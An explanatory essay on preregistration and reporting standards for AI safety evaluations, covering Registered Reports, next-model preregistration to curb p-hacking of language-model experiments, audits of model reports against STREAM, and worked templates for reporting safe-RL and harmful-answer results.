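In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to accept the paper before the researchers collect data. If they follow the plan, the journal publishes the paper whatever the result. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals have adopted it.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

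A little arithmetic shows why 96% is implausible. If a fraction *φ* of the hypotheses are true, and tests detect a true effect with probability 1 − β and give a false positive with probability α, the expected share of positive results is

$$\varphi\,(1-\beta)+(1-\varphi)\,\alpha$$

Researchers commonly aim for tests that detect a real effect 80% of the time and give a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. If tests met those targets, only 80% of results would be positive even if every hypothesis were true. A rate of 96% therefore implies that researchers or journals selected results, unless psychologists' tests are far more powerful than those targets. At the same targets, a rate of 44% would mean that about half of the hypotheses were true.

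However, the gap between the two groups probably overstates the effect of the format. Researchers may choose Registered Reports to test ideas they doubt or to repeat earlier studies that look fragile. The ordinary papers may also be unusual, because they were found by searching for phrases such as "test the hypothesis", according to *Positive result rates in psychology*, an earlier version of the comparison. Even if these differences make the 44% unrepresentative, the 96% is still not credible.

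Preregistration without a journal's promise to publish has had less effect. *Preregistration in practice* compared psychology studies with a prize or badge for preregistration to similar studies without preregistration. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but they did not report fewer positive results or smaller effects. In economics, Decker and Ottaviani cite work that found registration alone had no effect, but there was less sign of manipulation when researchers had registered a complete analysis plan.

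One likely reason is that a preregistered study with a null result may still go unpublished. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites evidence that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, against 48% of negative ones. At those rates, if half of all trials were positive, 67% of published trials would be positive, even if every team followed its plan exactly. An AI company that tests its own model also decides whether to publish the result, so a private plan would not reduce this bias.

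### Plans for experiments on language models

Researchers had proposed preregistration for machine learning before the current interest in testing language models. In 2023, Hofman and colleagues adapted it to predictive modelling, and Gringras cites their work as evidence that preregistration is feasible in computational research.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, extends preregistration to experiments in which a language model takes the place of a human participant, for example to see how it negotiates. The researcher chooses the model, the wording of the prompt, the randomness of the answers, the number of retries, the treatment of refusals, the rule for interpreting an answer and the statistical test. Twelve wordings, three models, three levels of randomness, three ways to treat refusals and three outcome measures already combine into 972 versions of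 one experiment.

Vaccaro argues that such experiments are unusually easy to manipulate because they are as flexible as experiments on people and as cheap to rerun as ordinary benchmarks, whose questions and scoring are fixed. A safety test that uses purpose-written prompts and a language model as judge has the same weakness.

Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present them as a check on each other.

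Vaccaro's template asks for the following before the main experiment:

- the exact version of each model, the date of access and all settings
- the full text of every prompt
- the number of prompts and the models that the researcher tried in pilot runs
- the primary outcome, the statistical test and the result that would count as support
- the rules for refused or unreadable answers and, if a model scores the answers, its version and prompt

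The pilot history is the most useful addition for AI research. Trying fifteen prompts may be good practice, but a reader should know if the final one was chosen because it gave the expected result.

### Testing on the next model

A template cannot prove that its author hadn't already run the experiment. In a clinical trial, the data don't exist until patients enrol, but anyone can question a released language model in private and register the plan afterwards. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way round this:

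1. Develop the prompts, settings and analysis on current models.
2. Register them, together with a rule that determines which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to be released.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model.

Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, a model judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, it compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half of the pairs. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as a successful manipulation if the model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. They then checked whether the same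 combination succeeded on the next model.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Usable results | 197 | 184 |
| Results that reached the bar | 23 (12%) | 44 (24%) |
| Of these, reached it again on the next model | 6 (26%) | 12 (27%) |
| Blocked by the protocol | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |

Thomas and colleagues also registered their own experiment. The first eligible release was Grok 4.20, on which six of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model failed. That is encouraging, but it is only seven results from one model. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 49% to 97%.

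The 73% for the food diaries is close to the 76% in the second row of the table, which is the chance that any combination, chosen for whatever reason, would miss the bar. Choosing a combination because it had worked on the last model therefore gave almost no advantage on the next, which is what the protocol is meant to achieve. For the peer reviews, the gap between 26% and 12% suggests that some manipulations did carry over.

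A better measure of the protocol's benefit is what a researcher could find without it. At least one of the 11 combinations reached the bar on 15 of the 18 models that gave usable answers about the diaries. A researcher free to try all 11 could therefore have found a false effect on most models, while one who had committed to a single combination would have found one about a quarter of the time.

The experiment's threshold was low, though. Thomas and colleagues note that with 100 pairs, a result is significant at the 5% level only if the model chooses the second day at least 59% of the time. Only two of the 184 results reached 59%, and neither did so again on the next model. The experiment therefore provides little direct evidence about false findings that would pass an ordinary significance test.

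The protocol didn't seem to hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues selected diary pairs so that the second day really was lower more often, testing the next model confirmed the effect about as often as retesting the same model did.

For safety research, this approach works best when researchers use the language model as a measuring instrument. For example, a team could register the instructions for judging harmful answers, then use the next eligible model as the judge. The approach also suits claims about a training method, because researchers could apply the method to the next model with downloadable weights. It doesn't suit claims that a particular model is safe, because testing its successor wouldn't show whether the original model is safe.

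### What happened to one registered safety study

Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* shows what registration can and can't do for a safety evaluation. The original plan included 500 questions meant to measure sycophancy, but they turned out to be factual questions about AI, such as whether a model uses self-attention, a standard component of language models. After data collection had begun, Gringras replaced them with opinion questions through an addendum to the plan and kept the original 500 as a control with no safety content.

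In an unregistered study, a swap like this could have gone unnoticed and hidden an unwelcome result. Here, readers can compare the original and replacement questions. None of the scaffolds significantly reduced accuracy on the original questions, so the replacement did not remove evidence of harm. An addendum written during data collection still deserves less trust than a plan written before collection began.

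The registration also exposed failed predictions. Only one of Gringras's four predictions about individual benchmarks held up. The critic scaffold reduced sycophancy as predicted, but it did not clearly produce the expected increase in over-refusal (32.0% against 30.9%). Gringras had also predicted no change on TruthfulQA, where map-reduce caused the largest loss. Without the registration, Gringras could have presented that loss as a predicted result.

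Gringras also used a simpler statistical model than planned, added a sixth language model, and mistakenly gave the scaffolds half the registered output limit. The plan called for a specification curve, which shows the result under many reasonable combinations of analysis choices, in this case 1,000 to 2,000. The final paper has a main curve with 18 combinations and an exploratory one with 384. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18 combinations of the main curve and in 233 of the 256 exploratory combinations that included it, so the main result is unlikely to depend on the reduced analysis.

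Gringras registered a follow-up experiment separately, with a plan to use new questions. However, all 600 questions came from the main dataset, and Gringras did not run the planned statistical tests, so the paper treats the results as descriptive. Gringras designed the comparison of multiple-choice and open-ended questions before collecting the data but labelled it exploratory, so the format effect still needs a confirmatory test.

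Registration made these problems visible, along with the unplanned keyword scoring in the earlier version, but it did not prevent them. A Registered Report might have prevented the first problem, because reviewers who read the plan in advance could have asked how a question about self-attention measures sycophancy.

### Exploration and speed

A preregistered plan restricts only which results researchers can call confirmatory, and Registered Reports allow unplanned analyses as long as they are labeled as such. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the Registered Reports as more rigorous and no less novel or creative. The sample of papers is small, but the ratings don't support some researchers' worry that plans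 discourage discovery. The main drawback of a plan is that an interesting unexpected result needs a second experiment before anyone should rely on it.

Speed is a harder problem. The next-model protocol causes little delay, since the median wait for an eligible release was about ten days in the period Thomas and colleagues studied. But peer review of a plan can take much longer, and the models may be out of date by the time it finishes. Gringras tested Claude Opus 4.6 as available in February 2026, and by the end of May Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

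A developer can avoid most of the delay by registering one plan and applying it to every new model. This would also make the results comparable between releases. Registered Reports are too slow for deciding whether to release a particular model, but they would work for questions that will still matter after that model is replaced, such as whether a training method reduces harmful answers.

### Secret pilots and vague plans

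The next-model protocol works well against secret pilot runs by outside researchers but poorly against those by AI companies, because a company can test its own next model for months before anyone else sees it. For the protocol to work, the company would have to commit to testing a competitor's next model, or let an outside evaluator use questions the company has never seen.

Researchers could also register many plans privately and reveal only the one that worked. If each false plan had a 27% chance of success, as with the food diaries, five independent ones would have a 79% chance of producing at least one success. Thomas and colleagues reply that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates and that another, the Open Science Framework, makes every registration public after a delay. These measures help, but someone determined to cheat could register different versions on several registries.

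Vague plans are easier to deal with, because a registry or journal can require exact prompts, a named judge and a numerical margin. Thomas and colleagues add the useful standard that a stranger should be able to tell from the plan whether any newly released model is eligible. But a precise plan has little effect unless someone compares it with the paper, and nobody in AI research has that job.

### Known results and withdrawn models

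None of these proposals solves the problem that researchers can see earlier results on public benchmarks before they preregister. A researcher who has read the published results for safe reinforcement learning knows roughly which cost limits the older algorithms fail. If the researcher chose a limit of 10 because the older algorithms fail it, registering that limit would still be a genuine preregistration, but the comparison would favour the new algorithm.

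Someone outside the team could draw new seeds and simulated room layouts after registration, so that the researchers couldn't have tried them in advance. This would prevent the researchers from selecting among runs of the new algorithm. It would do little about a cost limit chosen to suit that algorithm, because the older algorithms' average costs would probably stay much the same. To address that problem, the plan would have to commit to a limit set by an outside requirement or to a wide range of limits.

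A model may also become unavailable before the researchers finish. Thomas and colleagues recommend stating in advance what researchers will do in that case, and they themselves planned to discard any model that gave unusable answers more than half of the time. A model can also change without notice. In Gringras's study, 2,000 answers on sycophancy came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, so Gringras had to exclude them from the analysis.

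If researchers save every answer, others can still check the scoring after a model is no longer available, as Gringras did by rescoring old answers with a new method. But they can't test the model on new questions unless its developer has published the weights. If a critic suspects that a registered test of a closed model used the wrong questions, they may be unable to try better ones.

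## What should a report of a safety improvement contain?

Readers can compare a paper with its plan only if both contain the same details. In medicine, the SPIRIT guideline covers a trial's protocol, or detailed plan, and the CONSORT guideline covers the paper. One group of researchers updated both in 2025. AI research has newer standards, but none of those described here deals specifically with claims that a system has become safer.

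### What trial reports have to include

The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items to include in a trial report. Researchers must define each outcome precisely. They must also report and explain any important changes they made after the trial began, including outcomes and analyses they had not planned. For harms, they must explain how they looked for them and report all those found in each group. The method matters because researchers who ask every patient about nausea will find more of it than those who wait for complaints.

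The *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items for a trial protocol. One is an explanation of why the researchers chose the comparator, which they have to write before they have any results. *Guidelines for Reporting Outcomes in Trial Reports* (2022) adds 17 items to CONSORT, including why the researchers chose each outcome and how large a difference they designed the trial to detect.

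The extension for substitute outcomes, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, is the most relevant to simulated robots. Researchers who measure blood pressure instead of heart attacks, for example, must explain why and give evidence that the substitute is valid for that treatment and those patients. A simulated cost is also a substitute, but papers on safe reinforcement learning rarely give evidence that a lower cost means fewer real accidents.

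A recent trial of squat exercises, *Unrestricted Versus Restricted Anterior Knee Displacement During Bodyweight Squat Training*, is a good example of how to disclose a change in outcomes. The researchers had registered three primary outcomes but kept only one, a disability questionnaire. They state that they made this change during the analysis and had not planned it. They also treat three measures missing from the registry as exploratory. In their one-paragraph disclosure, they tell readers to give the main result less weight.

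### Do journals' endorsements improve reporting?

Many medical journals endorse CONSORT. Hopewell and colleagues cite a Cochrane review that combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Trial reports in endorsing journals covered 25 of 27 checklist items more completely than those in other journals. Endorsement may not have caused the difference, because endorsing journals may also have more staff or attract more careful researchers.

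Researchers can cite the guideline without following it. *Statistical quality in RCTs of technology-based rehabilitation after spinal cord injury* examined eight trials that all cited CONSORT, and four did not clearly separate primary from secondary outcomes. Eight trials are too few to estimate how common this is.

Compliance with reporting checklists also varies by item. *Low-quality of patient-reported outcome reporting in randomized clinical trials* found that 89% of 116 depression trials fully defined their outcomes, but only 14% reported important changes to their methods. Many of the other trials may have had no changes to report, so we can't tell from this figure how many researchers concealed them. A better checklist would require researchers to write "no changes" when there were none, since a false statement is harder to excuse than an omission.

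### What the AI standards add

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, does require some statements of this kind. For example, developers must say so if they did not repeat a test under other conditions or if no notable disagreements arose about the results. The standard has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders.

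| Subject | CONSORT and SPIRIT | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Explain the choice of comparator | Give human scores, or explain their absence and offer another reference point |
| Changes | List unplanned outcomes and analyses, with reasons | Say whether score thresholds date from before the test, and justify departures from a benchmark's usual method |
| Uncertainty | Effect size with an interval | Score with an interval, and the number of runs |
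| Scoring | Who assessed outcomes, and whether they knew the treatment | Who or what graded the answers, and how well a judge model agreed with other graders |
| Unwanted effects | All harms in each group | No item on over-refusal |
| Evidence that would change the conclusion | No separate item | Describe it, and say whether the developer registered it in advance |

The last row is the most useful addition. In an invented example from STREAM, a developer tells two government institutes in advance that any three of five findings would raise a model's risk level. One of these findings is that the model increases novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points. The developer can still change its interpretation later, but it has to acknowledge the change.

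*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish and justify each assumption behind safety claims based on tests. It lists ten, including the assumption that a model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous task it stands for. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if the justifications were inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart think several of the assumptions cannot be justified at present, especially for AI systems that act on their own, so enforcing this rule strictly could halt much current work. Whether that would be right depends on how dangerous the systems are, but declaring the assumptions would be useful even if regulators could not halt development.

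### How far model reports comply

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM criteria. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria fully or partly, but the best-reported single tests for o3 and Opus 4 each met only 11, and the best for Gemini met five.

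None of the reports met the other seven criteria, one of which was to state what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not say how the results would combine into a higher risk rating.

OpenAI's report on o3 named the format of a virology troubleshooting test but did not explain how that format might affect the comparison with the older o1. Both models scored 59% on a version with a single correct answer per question, which suggested no increase in a dangerous capability. After the report came out, the test's designers published a recommendation to use a harder version, on which o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

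Reed and colleagues also helped write the STREAM standard, so they judged the reports by their own criteria, though they invited each company to object. The reports came out before the standard existed, and reporting may have improved since. But Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already relatively open, so the audit probably makes the industry's reporting in 2025 look better than it was.

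The audit also covered only benchmarks, which may be the best-reported kind of test. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that model reports gave too little information to interpret the results of biological tests other than benchmarks. Benchmarks made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological evaluations, but only about 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's.

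*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger survey, using a system that gathers published results and displays what is missing from each. It covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold.

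The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for, equivalent to 3 of 28 fields. That figure is probably too low. The system takes much of its documentation from automatically generated summaries, which existed for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so a benchmark could score badly because nobody had processed its paper. None of the benchmarks had a link to a preregistration, but preregistrations may still exist.

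### A template for safe reinforcement learning

A paper that claims to have made a trained agent safer could report the following, most of which earlier researchers have already proposed or done:

- the outside requirement behind the cost limit, or a statement that there is none
- reward and cost at several limits, next to those of an agent trained without protection
- each kind of unsafe event separately
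- cost during training and at the end, with the rule for choosing the checkpoint
- the number of settings tried for every method, including the baselines
- the number of seeds, and a confidence interval for the difference between methods
- every departure from the plan, or a statement that there were none

An invented paper on a robot that must press buttons and avoid hazards shows how this affects a claim. Each episode has 1,000 steps, and the cost limit is 25. The abstract reads: "Our method reduces unsafe behaviour by 40% and is the only one to satisfy the safety constraint." The new method had a cost of 24 and an older method had a cost of 40, with three seeds each. The researchers tried 20 settings for the new method and one for the older method.

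They then fill in the template. They try 20 settings for both methods and run the final comparison with ten seeds. No step involves two hazards at once.

| Measure | New method | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at a limit of 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Cost at a limit of 25 | 24 | 27 |
| 95% interval for that cost | 19 to 29 | 22 to 32 |
| Cost at a limit of 50 | 47 | 46 |
| Reward at a limit of 25 | 14 | 15 |
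| Steps in a hazard circle, limit of 25 | 12 | 21 |
| Steps touching a moving object, limit of 25 | 12 | 6 |
| Unsafe steps per episode during training, limit of 25 | 60 | 45 |

Equal tuning changes the result most. The gap in cost shrinks from 16 steps to 3, so about four fifths of the original improvement came from a badly tuned baseline. If the cost varies between seeds with a standard deviation *s* of 6.4 for both methods, the interval for the difference with *n* = 10 seeds is

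$$(24-27)\pm t_{18}\,s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}=-3\pm 2.10\times 6.4\times\sqrt{0.2}\approx -3\pm 6$$

The new method could therefore have 9 fewer unsafe steps than the older one, or 3 more. Only the new method passes at a limit of 25, but both methods fail at 10 and pass at 50. The researchers took the limit of 25 from earlier papers, so they have no outside reason to prefer the result at that limit.

An honest abstract would be less impressive: "With equal tuning, our method and an older one had similar costs after training. Ours touched moving objects in twice as many steps and was less safe during training." If an agent without protection has a cost of 90, the paper could add that both methods remove at least 70% of the unsafe steps. That result is still useful, but it doesn't favor the new method.

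Other papers would benefit from the template, such as the one on CAPS, which led CDT at every limit.

The extra work is moderate. The original experiment took 63 training runs, 60 for the new method (20 settings with three seeds each) and three for the older one. The full version takes 180, 120 for tuning and 60 for the final comparison. Trying only five settings per method would reduce the total to 90. Reporting the separate hazards and the training cost requires no extra runs.

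### A template for language models

A claim about a language model needs different items, because the reported improvement depends largely on the judge and the prompts, as it does on the cost limit for robots. In another invented example, a developer announces that its new model "halves harmful answers". The test used 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harmful answers, according to the judge | 4.0% before, 2.0% now |
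| Corrected for the judge's errors | About 2.3% before, 1.7% now |
| Harmless requests refused | 3% before, 7% now |
| Baseline | The developer's model from a year ago; the release in between had 2.2%, according to the same judge |
| Specification curve | Harmful answers fell by 8% to 55% over 24 analyses, with a median of 27% |

The correction rearranges the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, using the judge's hit rate (TPR) and false alarm rate (FPR) for each model:

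$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{reported rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

Here the judge catches 90% of harmful answers from both models but wrongly flags 2% of the old model's harmless answers and 0.5% of the new model's. The true reduction is about 26% instead of 50%.

Measuring false alarms this precisely takes a lot of human labelling. In a sample answer written for STREAM, experts check 192 of the judge's 1,920 grades. That is enough to catch a judge that is often wrong, but with 192 harmless answers from each model, we would expect about four false alarms for the old model and one for the new, too few to tell the two rates apart. Developers would need to label thousands of answers or state that the correction is uncertain.

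To make the specification curve, the developer scores the same answers with three judges, four cut-offs for harm and two ways of treating evasive answers, which gives 24 combinations. It then plots the 24 reductions from smallest to largest and marks the choices behind each one. In all 24 combinations, the new model gives fewer harmful answers, but a 50% reduction is near the top of the range. The curve can still mislead if the developer chooses the combinations after seeing the results, or includes many that are nearly identical. It also cannot correct an error that all three judges share.

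An equivalence margin is the right way to test a claim that something has not changed. Suppose the developer had also promised that over-refusal would rise by less than 1 percentage point. The observed rise is 4 points, with a 95% interval from about 2.7 to 5.3, so the developer would have broken that promise. Even if the true refusal rate had stayed at 3%, the developer would have needed about 4,600 harmless prompts per model for an 80% chance of showing that any rise was below 1 point.

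The report should also explain where the prompts came from. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* usefully warns that its prompts are deliberately difficult and that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. But OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled imperfectly, which can favour a new model over them. If two models each fail on a different 2% of prompts, a test made of the first model's failures will make the second look almost perfect. A random sample of new prompts would not favour either model.

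### Who could enforce these standards?

Conferences are in the best position to enforce reporting standards for research papers because they can reject submissions. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes it as perhaps the field's most successful reporting standard. The checklist covers the settings researchers tried and the number of runs. A conference could add the number of settings tried for each baseline with little extra work.

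Reuel and colleagues are more pessimistic about checklists, arguing that such forms duplicate work and that developers have generally not adopted them. They therefore collect existing results automatically and show readers the gaps, without grades or pass marks. The two views may both be right, since researchers need a conference to accept their papers, but an AI company can publish a model report without anyone's approval.

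The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broader set of tests and its varied work with outside testers. Public rankings give companies some reason to test more, but a broad set of tests can still include badly chosen baselines.

Outside evaluators can check results that readers can't. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026 and published its own summary. It disclosed those dates and that OpenAI had turned off the biological content filter, so readers know that the results describe the model without that protection. Eight days is a short time for such work, and evaluators who depend on a company for access can't easily demand more. A regulator could require companies to give evaluators access for a minimum period.

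Any of these bodies could end up rewarding box-ticking. STREAM tries to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. Its wording was also clarified after five people used a draft to grade two reports. But STREAM acknowledges that a report can meet every criterion even if the tests are badly flawed. The safe reinforcement learning template has the same weakness, since "We used the standard limit of 25" would fill in the item on the cost limit without justifying the limit. A reviewer could refuse to let the paper call a policy "safe" unless the limit comes from an outside requirement.

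Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some details. A full description of a biological test could help an attacker, the methods for getting the best performance from a model may be commercially valuable, and published questions can end up in training data. STREAM allows developers to redact parts of an example question, or to show sensitive details to an independent body that confirms in the report what it has seen. Reed and colleagues add that publishing a single question carries much less risk of contamination than publishing the whole test. These reasons seldom apply to the number of prompts, the confidence interval, the over-refusal rate or the version of the baseline model, so a developer that leaves those out should have to explain why.
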